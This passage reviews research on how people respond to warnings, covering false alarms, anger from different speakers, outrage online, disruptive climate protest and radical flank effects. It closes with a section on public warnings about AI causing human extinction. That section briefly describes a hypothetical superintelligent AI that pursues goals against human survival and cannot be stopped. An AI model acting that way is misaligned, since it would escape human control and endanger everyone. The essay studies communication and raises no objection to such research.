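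These people didn't seem to know how often the warnings were false. About 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10. The actual rate did not predict these ratings, which in turn did not predict what people did. They may have learned from experience without being able to put it into words, but counties with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways the study didn't measure. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution".

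A larger study of the southeastern states found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, analysed four surveys covering 4,162 residents and found that a county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. However, about 30 percent of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false, so the study provides little evidence about how people respond to warnings that are usually right.

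In a simulated task about icy roads, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found that telling people the probability of freezing significantly improved compliance with the advice, while modestly reducing false alarms did not. A listener who hears "one chance in four" has less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens.

People can also tire of warnings without deciding that they are unreliable. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used the timing of more than 3,000 alerts to study whether civilians sought shelter. An earlier version, *Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, reports that people responded quickly but that their response weakened over time, most of all during a long state of emergency. The quality of the alerts couldn't explain the decline. The researchers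 estimated that people's responses prevented 35 to 45 percent of casualties, and that 8 to 15 percent of casualties in later periods could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they had at first.

The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is mixed, and even where they seem to reduce it, many people still respond. But tornado warnings have advantages that a warning of global catastrophe lacks. People get many of them, each is over within hours, and some are followed by a tornado. Someone who warns of a nuclear war can be wrong, or seem wrong, for decades, and can be proved right only once. If people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning can also look like a false alarm.

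#### Fixed deadlines

Predictions with dates are easier to disprove, and climate campaigners have made many of them. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy argued in a *Nature* essay, "Three years to safeguard our climate", that the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would become "almost unattainable" if emissions did not begin to fall by 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* revisited the essay in 2020.

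In 2018, a special IPCC report concluded that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 percent from their 2010 level by 2030. Campaigners and journalists turned this into a new deadline, claiming that the world had twelve years left. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) asked the IPCC to openly challenge this use of its report.

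When a deadline passes, campaigners who stand by it imply that it is too late, a message Mann feared would make people give up. If they set a new one, their earlier warning looks like a false alarm. The geographer Mike Hulme, one of Asayama's co-authors, also objects to the 1.5°C goal itself, which he told Grist had always been impossible, or very nearly so.

The essay in *Nature*, however, made a conditional forecast about a target, and the forecast has held up fairly well. Emissions did not begin a lasting decline in 2020, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. But a reader who remembers only "three years" may think it predicted a disaster that never happened.

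Forecasts of catastrophe itself are more vulnerable to doubt. Eleven predictions of climate apocalypse made before 2000 put it an average of 22 years away, and 68 later ones put it an average of 21 years away. A listener who has heard several of these has good reason to doubt the next one, even if the physics behind it is sound. This is a practical reason not to invent dates, apart from any duty not to exaggerate. The heat letter also gives a year, 2060, but it states what has to happen for the forecast to come true, and deaths before then will show whether the city is on that path.

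### Scientists who recommend policies

Listeners also consider a speaker's motives. Someone who gains from being believed has a reason to sound alarmed whether or not the danger is real, so their alarm is weaker evidence. Some people dismiss warnings from AI companies as marketing for this reason, and many scientists worry that campaigning for a policy will make people suspect their motives too.

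John Kotcher and colleagues tested this worry in an experiment published in 2017. More than 1,200 Americans read about a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, then saw a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. PsyPost's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) lists the six versions of the post, in which Wilson either reported a recent finding, described the risks of climate change, discussed the pros and cons of several policies, called for action in general, supported limits on emissions from coal power plants, or supported building more nuclear plants.

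Only the nuclear statement lowered Wilson's credibility, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* reports that the drop was slight. Supporting limits on coal did no detectable harm, so people weren't simply punishing him for taking a side. Kotcher's team thought the issue he chose mattered more than the campaigning itself.

The posts were rather tame. One of Kotcher's co-authors notes in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that participants saw Wilson promote his interview but never saw the interview itself. Participants rated all six statements as more scientific than political. Kotcher's team did not test attacks on a party, rallies or civil disobedience. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than other participants did whether or not he campaigned, so his campaigning does not fully explain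 their lower trust.

*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up that Kotcher also worked on, compared how 2,453 Americans responded to scientists who gave only information and to scientists who also recommended a solution. The team later found errors in its data and published a correction (2019). In the corrected figures, recommending a controversial solution lowered the scientist's credibility when the subject was flu (−0.38), raised it when the subject was severe weather (0.26) and made almost no difference when it was climate change (−0.01). People's views of the scientist's motives, such as wanting to serve the public or to persuade it, helped explain these effects.

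Two small experiments by Anna Rabinovich and colleagues suggest that people's expectations about scientists' motives also matter. In the first, described in NAAEE's *Perceived Motives of Scientists Affect Believability of Climate Science*, 57 people read that climate scientists aim either to inform the public or to persuade it. Those who read about persuasion trusted scientists less. In the second, with 114 people, a text worked better when it matched what readers expected, whether that was persuasion or information. A scientist who openly argues for a policy may therefore lose less trust than one who seems to be hiding an argument in a list of facts.

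Some recommendations do seem to reduce trust. Risa Palm and colleagues found in 2020 that messages about the need to change individual behaviour or public policy lowered trust in climate scientists. Kotcher's result appears to conflict with this, but Wilson asked his readers for nothing that would change their daily lives. The loss of trust could be a form of reactance, as when a driver distrusts a scientist who wants to take away the car.

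These studies are hard to compare because they used different samples and measures of trust. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026) is a plan for a more systematic comparison. Its organisers received more than a hundred proposals and chose 20 to test on Americans. They will measure whether people think climate scientists are competent, honest, well-meaning and open. They will also offer participants the chance to donate to a scientific society, and will question some of them again a week later. They had not collected any data when they registered the plan in April 2026.

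Several of the 20 messages give people reasons unrelated to tone to trust climate scientists' judgement. One shows that old climate models predicted global warming accurately. Another presents two former sceptics, whose earlier doubts show that they weren't alarmed about everything. None of the messages compares an alarmed scientist with a calm one or tests trust in a scientist who campaigns, though in one a real oceanographer says that he cares about preventing harm from climate change. The results will therefore provide more evidence about how scientists can build trust than about whether blunt warnings destroy it.

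### Why anger costs some speakers more

Dave Wilson, the fictional scientist in Kotcher's study, was an older white man. Kotcher and his colleagues acknowledge that a female or nonwhite scientist might have had less freedom to campaign. They didn't test this, but other researchers have studied how people respond to anger from different speakers.

In 2008 Victoria Brescoll and Eric Uhlmann published three experiments on anger at work. In one, people watched a job interview in which an applicant described feeling either angry or sad after a colleague's lateness lost them a client. On average, viewers proposed a salary of almost $38,000 for the angry man, about $23,500 for the angry woman, and around $30,000 for the sad applicants. The viewers tended to attribute the man's anger to the situation and the woman's to her personality. When Brescoll and Uhlmann supplied an outside cause for the anger,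 the difference between men and women disappeared.

A listener's beliefs about how readily men and women get angry could affect how seriously they take a warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a danger is real, and believes that men and women would both sound angry about 80 percent of real dangers, but that men would sound angry about 20 percent of false ones and women about 60 percent. Anger would then raise the listener's estimate to 17 percent if the speaker is a man, but to less than 7 percent if the speaker is a woman. If the listener is wrong to expect women to sound angry about more false dangers, a woman's warning has less influence than it should, and the listener underestimates the danger.

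In 2015 Jessica Salerno and Liana Peter-Hagene found that a woman's anger can make people more confident in the opinion she is disputing. They had 210 students discuss a murder case online with what the students thought were other jurors, though the researchers had scripted all the comments. Four of the supposed jurors agreed with the student and one, given either a man's or a woman's name, disagreed. Students became less confident in their verdict when a holdout with a man's name expressed anger, but more confident when a holdout with a woman's name made the same arguments with the same anger. Fear and a neutral tone had no effect.

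The woman's anger changed the students' confidence, so they didn't simply ignore it. They may have taken it as a sign that she was wrong, or disliked her for it and kept to their verdict. Either way, she hurt her case more by sounding angry than by saying the same thing calmly.

Salerno, Peter-Hagene and Jay reported a similar pattern for race in 2019. Anger made Black holdouts less influential, but it did not make white holdouts less influential. Participants thought all the angry holdouts were more emotional, but held this against only women and Black people.

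The effects of race and sex may not simply add up, however. In a 2012 experiment on leaders who were assertive rather than angry, Robert Livingston and colleagues found that white women and Black men lost status by acting dominant, while Black women and white men did not.

The penalty for women has not always replicated. In experiments published in 2024, Roni Porat and Elizabeth Levy Paluck found that anger at work lowered the status of men and women alike. Attitudes may have changed since 2008, or the original result may have depended on the actors and story used. The experiments by Salerno's team are closer to a public warning, because one person tells a group that it is mistaken, but no one in them warns of a danger.

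Not every woman who sounds angry loses her audience, but a man who found that anger worked for him should be careful about recommending it to others. Brescoll and Uhlmann's third experiment suggests a simple precaution, which is to explain what the anger is about. Someone who writes "the council has had these figures since March and hasn't opened a single cooling centre" gives readers a reason for the anger other than the writer's temperament.

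## Sharing, mobilising supporters and the effect on moderate groups

In most experiments on tone, the researchers decide who reads each message, so a harsh version and a calm one get the same number of readers. Outside the laboratory, people choose what to pass on. A letter that persuades a smaller share of its readers can still persuade more people if enough of them send it to others:

total effect = number of readers × average effect per reader

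Suppose the heat scientist wants the public to support more cooling centres, and is choosing between a calm letter and one that calls the city council cowards. In the invented numbers below, the harsh letter always reaches five times as many people, but its effect on them varies.

| Letter | Readers | Won over, per 100 | Turned against the plan, per 100 | Change in supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
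| Calm | 10,000 | 4 | 0 | +400 |
| Harsh, no backlash | 50,000 | 2 | 0 | +1,000 |
| Harsh, some backlash | 50,000 | 2 | 1.5 | +250 |
| Harsh, strong backlash | 50,000 | 2 | 3 | −500 |

Without any backlash, the harsh letter is half as persuasive as the calm one, so it wins more supporters once it has more than twice as many readers. With some backlash, it still gains supporters, but it would need more than 80,000 readers to gain more than the calm letter. With strong backlash, every additional reader makes the result worse. "At least it got people talking" is therefore a good defence of a harsh message only if the message's average effect on readers is positive.

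Reaching some readers also matters more than reaching others. The extra 40,000 may mostly be friends of people who already agree, or may see the letter because an opponent shared it to mock it. One reader who starts organising for cooling centres could help more than a hundred who would only tell a pollster they support them.

### Outrage and sharing

In 2017 William Brady and colleagues studied what makes political messages spread, using more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted "moral-emotional" words, such as "hate", which express both a moral judgement and a feeling. According to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, they found that each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20 percent more retweets.

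Brady's team also found that these words increased sharing more within each political side than between sides. Much of the extra reach was therefore among people the writer had less need to persuade.

Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn challenged the finding that tweets with more moral-emotional words are shared more in 2021. They tested it on several collections of tweets and compared it with a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. Counting moral-emotional words predicted retweets no better than counting those letters. Brady and Jay Van Bavel responded with a new replication and a meta-analysis, in which moral-emotional words were again associated with more sharing on average.

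The replication makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. People may use moral language mostly about events that everyone is already discussing, or the people who use it may have keener followers. In either case, adding "shameful" to a tweet would not get a scientist more shares.

The effect of emotional language on sharing also depends on the topic. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* reports that after the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, tweets that were more negative got more retweets, while positive language made no detectable difference. But *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that in tweets about COVID-19 research, each positive emotional word was associated with 7.5 percent more retweets, while negative words made no detectable difference. People who share scientific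 papers may be looking for good news, or just for interesting news.

All this evidence is observational, but the 63-country tournament assigned its messages at random. Its gloomy message made people more willing to share a post but did not change their average belief or policy support.

Getting attention can also change how people communicate. Brady and colleagues reported in 2021 that Twitter users who got more likes and retweets than usual for expressing outrage later expressed more of it. Someone who sounds an alarm online may become harsher over the years without deciding to, because followers reward the harshest posts and people who have stopped reading give no feedback.

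When many people express outrage at the same target, onlookers may start to sympathise with the target. Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin tested this in six studies with 3,377 participants, published in 2018. They showed participants a racist, sexist or unpatriotic post followed by angry replies, and asked them to judge one of the people replying. A reply that seemed like standing up for something when it was the only one looked more like bullying when many others had joined in. Participants judged it more harshly then because they felt sorrier for the offender.

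So a writer could be right to call the council cowards, as could each of the five thousand people who repeat it, and the council could still gain public sympathy. However, the offenders in these studies were individuals who had written something nasty, and people may feel less sympathy for an oil company or a government.

### Angry people and activism

A harsh message could also work by getting people who already agree with it to do more. Several surveys suggest that anger has this effect. In a 2021 study of more than 5,000 Australians, Samantha Stanley and colleagues found that people who felt angrier about climate change were more involved in activism and had better mental health. Thea Gregersen and colleagues reported in 2023 that among about 2,000 Norwegians, anger was more closely linked to activism than the other climate emotions in the survey, such as fear and hope.

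Davies-Rommetveit and Douch (2026), in *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, surveyed people on the mailing list of Extinction Rebellion UK, a group known for civil disobedience, about repression such as arrests and restrictions on protest. Repression was associated with more contempt, which was linked to a greater intention to break rules in protest, and with more fear, which reduced that intention. Among these committed activists, the contempt mostly outweighed the fear.

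Surveys like these can't establish that anger causes activism, and an invented example shows how misleading they could be. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people are deeply committed to the climate, and 80 of those 100 are angry. Half of the committed people go to protests, whether or not they are angry. Of the other 900 people, 180 are angry and 2 percent of the 900 go to protests, again regardless of anger. Anger has no effect on who protests in this example. Yet about 17 percent of the angry people protest and only about 3 percent of the rest do, because most of the committed people are angry.

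Activism could also be causing the anger. Someone who spends a year lobbying a council that ignores them will probably get angrier. Researchers can adjust for commitment and past activism, as Davies-Rommetveit and Douch did, but the adjustment is only as good as the questions used to measure them.

These surveys also do not directly support advice about tone, because they measure how angry people are about the climate, not how they react to an angry letter. A reader could be furious after seeing a table of deaths in dry prose, yet dismiss a furious letter. In the American megastudy of climate advocacy, the message that most reliably got people to act was that their actions worked and that they would make friends.

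### From harsh words to blocked roads

Researchers have studied disruptive protest much more than harsh language, but people often use the protest results to argue about both. An early version of the best-known paper on the subject, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, lists inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic alongside blocking traffic and damaging property. But a blockade makes people late for work and may be illegal, while an insult in a newspaper only puts a reader in a bad mood. People who resent blockades may therefore not mind harsh language. They could also object to harsh language but tolerate a blockade, since protesters can sit in a road and still be polite.

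Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published the final version as *The activist's dilemma* (2020). They ran six experiments, with 3,399 participants according to Psyciencia, on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its protesters used tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the cause itself less, largely regardless of their earlier views. They tended to see extreme protests as immoral, which made them feel less connected to the movement and less similar to its members.

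The dilemma is that the same actions also attract attention and put pressure on institutions. Activists may not see it as a dilemma. In the earlier version of the paper, self-described activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they expected these to win over the public.

The campaign researcher James Ozden objects, in a critique summarised in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, that everyone in these experiments reads about a protest, whether it is extreme or moderate, while in real life few people hear about moderate protests. This argument has the same limit as the earlier one about reach. A larger audience can make up for extreme protests persuading a smaller share of the people who see them, but it does more damage if those protests turn people against the cause on average.

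#### Just Stop Oil's coverage

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) counted newspaper articles from March 2022 to March 2025. It found that Just Stop Oil, a British group that demanded an end to new oil and gas licences, got considerably more coverage than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion held a peaceful march in London with hundreds of times as many people as any Just Stop Oil protest had attracted, but Just Stop Oil still got more coverage that month.

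The group's protests also increased mentions of climate change in sports coverage. In July 2023, after activists disrupted Wimbledon and a cricket match, 427 sports articles mentioned climate change, compared with an average of 157.

Much of this attention did little to help the message. The researchers searched a news database that sorts articles by subject, largely automatically. It most often classed the stories as civil unrest or crime, and it listed tennis as a subject almost as often as climate change. The *Daily Mail* used "eco-zealots" in 792 of its 2,506 articles mentioning the group. Berglund and colleagues conclude that Just Stop Oil made new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue and did not turn the public against climate policy, but that its effect on support for the climate movement was less clear.

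#### Whether the cause suffers

*Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, a University of Pennsylvania poll of Americans, found that 46 percent said tactics like blocking traffic reduced their support for efforts to address climate change, while 13 percent said they increased it. But when the pollsters reminded only some participants of such protests, the reminder had no effect on their beliefs about climate change. Someone who says "you're only hurting your own cause" may be sincerely annoyed but wrong about how that annoyance affects their opinions.

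Several experiments likewise suggest that people direct their annoyance at the activists. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 people in Britain. Reading about activists who blockaded and spray-painted property lowered participants' opinions of those activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider climate movement or for action on climate change.

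Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, isolated the effect of blocking a road. They gave about 1,700 people in Germany a news report about a protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the protesters stood in a park, in another they blocked the adjacent street, and in a third they blocked the street and drivers attacked them. People disapproved of the blockades but supported the protesters' demands as much as before, and the drivers' violence made no difference. The participants were probably friendlier to the climate movement than most Germans, since they came from social media and the researchers' own mailing list and rated the protest in the park 8 out of 11 on average.

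A much larger experiment had a worse result for activists. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, who read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the less participants supported the group, the less willing they were to join the climate movement and the less they supported policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

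In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt describes a recent British trial that used real news coverage. The researchers found every mainstream news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years and picked 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. They compared 2,573 people who had each just read one article with 649 who had read none.

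| Measure | No article | Change among readers |
|---|---|---|
| Named the environment among the country's top problems | 13% | +13 points |
| Supported three environmental policies, on average | 47% | +3 points |
| Agreed with "I see myself as an environmentalist" | 54% | −5 points |
| Concern about climate change | – | No measurable change |
| Intention to act | – | No measurable change |

The rise in salience is large, but it was measured just after people had read about an environmental protest, and many may have forgotten it within days. Vandeweerdt's team wasn't sure whether the gain in policy support mattered more than the drop in the number of people who call themselves environmentalists, so they asked twelve colleagues. Six leaned towards the gain in policy support, one leaned towards the drop in environmentalists, and five thought it was too uncertain to say.

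These experiments partly disagree because they make different comparisons. Most of the experiments by Feinberg's team tested whether people prefer a disruptive protest to a moderate one, and people clearly don't. The British trial compared people who read about a disruptive protest with people who read nothing. If newspapers would have ignored a march, the British comparison is closer to the choice that activists face. But the difference in comparisons can't explain the French experiment, where extreme protests did worse than a control condition. People may respond differently to a real article, including what it says about the climate, than to a description of a protest, or France may differ from Britain.

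### How radicals can help moderates

A group that makes itself unpopular could still help others who want the same thing. The sociologist Herbert Haines used the term "radical flank effect" for the change that extreme groups cause in support for moderate ones. He studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and found that white donors gave more to moderate organisations as more radical ones became prominent (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). But such records can't establish the cause, because moderates might have been gaining support anyway, and radicals might have become more extreme to stand out from them.

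Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the idea in two experiments with 2,772 people. In the climate experiment, participants first read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it held peaceful marches and teach-ins, and others that it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The group's stated aim also varied between phasing out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years and ending all fossil fuel use within one year. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, Global Warming Warning, which lobbied, petitioned and held peaceful demonstrations.

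| Rating of the moderate group (0 to 100) | After peaceful first group | After violent first group |
|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics seemed | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Identification with it | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Support for it | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The gain in support was about 0.14 standard deviations. The moderate group gained about the same amount in the other experiment, on animal rights. Simpson and colleagues think this is a contrast effect. The moderate group seemed less radical next to a radical one, so people identified with it more.

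In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderate group by 0.24, roughly a quarter as much. This makes the tactics a poor choice for the radicals, unless the moderates are the ones who negotiate with the government. Radical tactics did not reduce support for the wider cause in either experiment.

The radical group's aim mattered much less than its tactics. Demanding an end to fossil fuels within a year did not increase support for the moderate climate group. People sometimes defend blunt or extreme statements by saying that they make milder ones sound reasonable. Simpson's team didn't vary insults or alarming language, but their closest test, an extreme demand without extreme behaviour, offers little support for that defence.

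The experiments also made the contrast between the two groups easy to see, as Simpson and colleagues point out. Participants read about one group after the other. Outside the experiments, someone who hears about a road blockade in March and a petition in June may just remember climate activists as a nuisance.

#### The motorway protests

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed onto gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic for a week. Markus Ostarek and colleagues at Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov question 1,741 people just before the campaign and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Their article appeared in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024, and an earlier account, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, gives the details.

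Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, an increase the researchers equate to 1.75 million people. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more.

The protests probably don't account for all 1.75 million. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the researchers' scale, and each additional point of awareness was associated with a 0.09-point rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying these gives about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the 0.06-point rise the researchers observed on their full measure of support. Other events must account for most of the rise, and an obvious candidate is COP27, the United Nations climate conference, which began the day before the blockade.

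Even the third is uncertain, because people who followed the news more closely that week would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the climate. Ostarek's team replies that these people should also have become more supportive of climate policy, and they didn't. If anything, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with slightly less support for policy, though chance could easily explain that. The reply is reasonable, but the survey asked about a radical group and a moderate one together, which may have prompted people to compare them.

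The results also hint at polarisation that the average doesn't show. People who already identified with Friends of the Earth seemed to become more supportive of climate policy as they became more aware of Just Stop Oil, while those who did not identify with Friends of the Earth seemed to become less supportive.

### Violence and nonviolence in the 1960s

The experiments measure what people say minutes or weeks after hearing of a protest. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) instead examines how Americans voted after Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Civil rights activists used disruption to get news coverage, and planned many Southern protests for the morning so that the film could reach New York in time for the evening broadcast. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent in mid-1963.

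Wasow compared counties within 100 miles of a protest in the two years before an election with similar counties further away. Being near nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Being near protests where protesters used violence lowered it by about 2 to 5 points in counties that were at least 90 percent white.

Wasow used rainfall to account for the possibility that violent protests may have broken out where white voters were already turning to the Republicans. Riots followed the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, but fewer happened where it rained, and rain in April shouldn't affect a November vote in any other way. Comparing wetter and drier counties suggested that violent protest reduced the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in mostly white counties. Rain earlier or later in April,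 when there was little protest, made no detectable difference.

Wasow then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the riots, using a smaller effect of about 2 points. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost to Richard Nixon, won about 75 percent of the simulations. This result depends on assuming that every vote Humphrey regained came from Nixon, though George Wallace was also running. Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so hundreds of counties provide fewer independent comparisons than their number suggests.

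The nonviolent protests in this study were often illegal and angered many people. Sit-ins and marches worked best when police or white mobs attacked the protesters on camera. Wasow's evidence therefore counts against violence by protesters, and it is a mistake to cite it against disruption in general, let alone harsh language. The political scientist Ryan Enos also warns in Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial attitudes have changed greatly since the 1960s and that the riots then were far more destructive than recent ones.

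### When a radical group helps and when it harms

Mari Chamberlain and Ole Jacob Madsen reviewed research on radical flanks in 2025. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, they concluded that radical groups usually affect support for moderate groups, and that the effect is more likely to be harmful when the radicals use violence. Moderates can benefit even if people don't like the radicals, but only if people find the radicals' concerns understandable and their behaviour within moral limits.

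Violence doesn't always hurt moderates in experiments. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, gave 485 people in Britain an article about students campaigning for greener university catering. In one version, a second group had harassed people who showed no interest in its petition and held a demonstration that injured a security guard. The moderate campaigners got more support in that version than in one where the second group was peaceful too. In a similar experiment on fracking with 455 Americans, the moderates gained little, but the violent group lost support relative to them. The moderates in Simpson's experiments also gained from stone-throwing. But participants in all these experiments read about two clearly separate groups, whereas television viewers who see a burning shop may not ask which organisation was responsible.

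Moderates can make the separation clearer themselves. *They're going too far* reports an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people in which a radical group increased support for a moderate one only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. Moderates who endorsed the radicals gained no support. This may help explain why the French experiment found no benefit to a moderate group.

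Distancing has drawbacks that an experiment of this kind can't measure. Activists who denounce each other in public may find it harder to work together, and journalists may write about the quarrel. A moderate group could limit the damage by repeating the radicals' reasons while rejecting their methods, for instance by saying "they are right about the heat, and we don't block ambulances."

News coverage also affects whether the public hears those reasons. The Hamburg researcher Hendrik Meyer and colleagues compared German reporting on Fridays for Future, known for school strikes and marches, with reporting on Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads. Journalists usually linked Fridays for Future to its demands, but wrote about Last Generation mainly in terms of extremism and crime. Meyer thinks Last Generation probably did more harm than good in Germany, and suggests that blocking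 cars there may have crossed the kind of moral line that violence crosses elsewhere. *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026) links the tone of news reports and activists' tactics to how people judge climate activism. It also links those judgements to people's willingness to make personal sacrifices to support climate action.

The choice of target may matter as well. In April 2022 Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots, and Social Change Lab's polling found no loss of support for climate policy. The researchers suspect the M25 protests were riskier because they mainly inconvenienced drivers. Someone watching the news can more easily see why a climate activist would block an oil depot.

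Finally, the public has to know that the moderates exist. Ostarek and colleagues think that radical flanks probably work best in large movements, where people can easily tell the groups apart. Most British people had heard of Friends of the Earth long before Just Stop Oil protesters climbed motorway gantries. Advocacy about AI also has blunt and moderate groups, but it is much younger, and voters who have heard of only one group can't compare it with another.

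## Warning the public that AI could cause human extinction

Nobody has been through anything like an extinction caused by AI, so someone who warns of one has to convince people that it could happen before they will worry about it, let alone act. By comparison, people who read that heat may kill three hundred residents a year have all been through a hot summer.

Most of these warnings concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Several companies are trying to build it. Such systems might pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and people might be unable to stop them. Malicious people might also use very capable AI to kill on an enormous scale, for instance by designing a pathogen that causes a pandemic. Many people who worry about these risks expect progress to speed up once AI can do AI research, a process they call recursive self-improvement.

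Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that accepting that AI could cause human extinction feels to most people like "a leap of faith". People engage poorly with a danger they can't connect to their own lives, and they underestimate how fast a self-reinforcing process can grow. Films like *The Terminator* give them something to picture, but also lead them to associate the subject with killer robots and superheroes. On this view, nuclear war was easier to warn about because Americans who watched *The Day After* in 1983 had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and millions of people still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

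An early YouGov poll fits this account fairly well. It found that 70 percent of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 44 percent thought the same of AI, which is still a lot of people for a danger with no precedent. Among those who often used AI tools, 63 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Using AI may make the danger easier to believe in, or frequent users may have read more about it.

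### Whether to lead with extinction

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that people who fear human extinction from AI make the danger harder to believe when they hedge. He describes a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence could start wiping people out within three years.

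Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say explicitly that AI threatens extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial.

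Soares concluded that the message had been too weak. Senator Ted Cruz was arguing that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance was arguing that it would protect established technology companies from new competitors. Both seemed to think they were discussing an ordinary industry. Soares finds this understandable, because asking only for an annual report seems "fishy" coming from people who say they believe everyone is about to die.

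The argument relies on the size of a request as evidence of how frightened the speaker is, much as listeners rely on tone. But a very frightened speaker may also make a small request because they think nothing bigger will pass. Politicians regularly compromise, so they should be able to recognize this. Soares admits that the fate of SB 1047 doesn't settle the matter, since he and his friend each took it as confirming their own view.

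Soares puts more weight on the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before publication, they asked roughly seven national security professionals for comments. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and that few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied. The endorsements show that some influential people will publicly endorse a very blunt warning. They are weak evidence about the general public, and a more cautious book might have received as many.

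By "courage" Soares means naming what one thinks is the real problem. He isn't recommending rudeness, since a speaker can name the problem while telling a senator that he needn't agree. Someone who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone lacks courage in this sense if they talk only about terrorists and bioweapons, or say that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention. The appeal to a tiny chance may also backfire. A commenter on the essay had often seen critics describe the whole movement as a trick for making people care about very unlikely disasters.

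Another commenter worried that if a speaker acts as though the danger is obvious, listeners who find the idea strange may wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots, and may not feel free to ask why anyone believes it. Soares agreed that it usually helps to consider what the listener already thinks, and said he didn't want anyone to pretend. So a speaker could follow his advice and still say something like "I know how this sounds, but I think it is the most likely way for both of us to die."

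Trippenbach and colleagues share the fear of extinction but would rather campaign on jobs and children's safety. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI, and another works for the campaign agency Blue State. They have practical experience of persuading people and a professional interest in the kind of campaign they recommend. They hope that anger about, for example, teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots will lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could also make a catastrophe less likely. They concede that such a campaign could stall after winning only age limits for chatbots.

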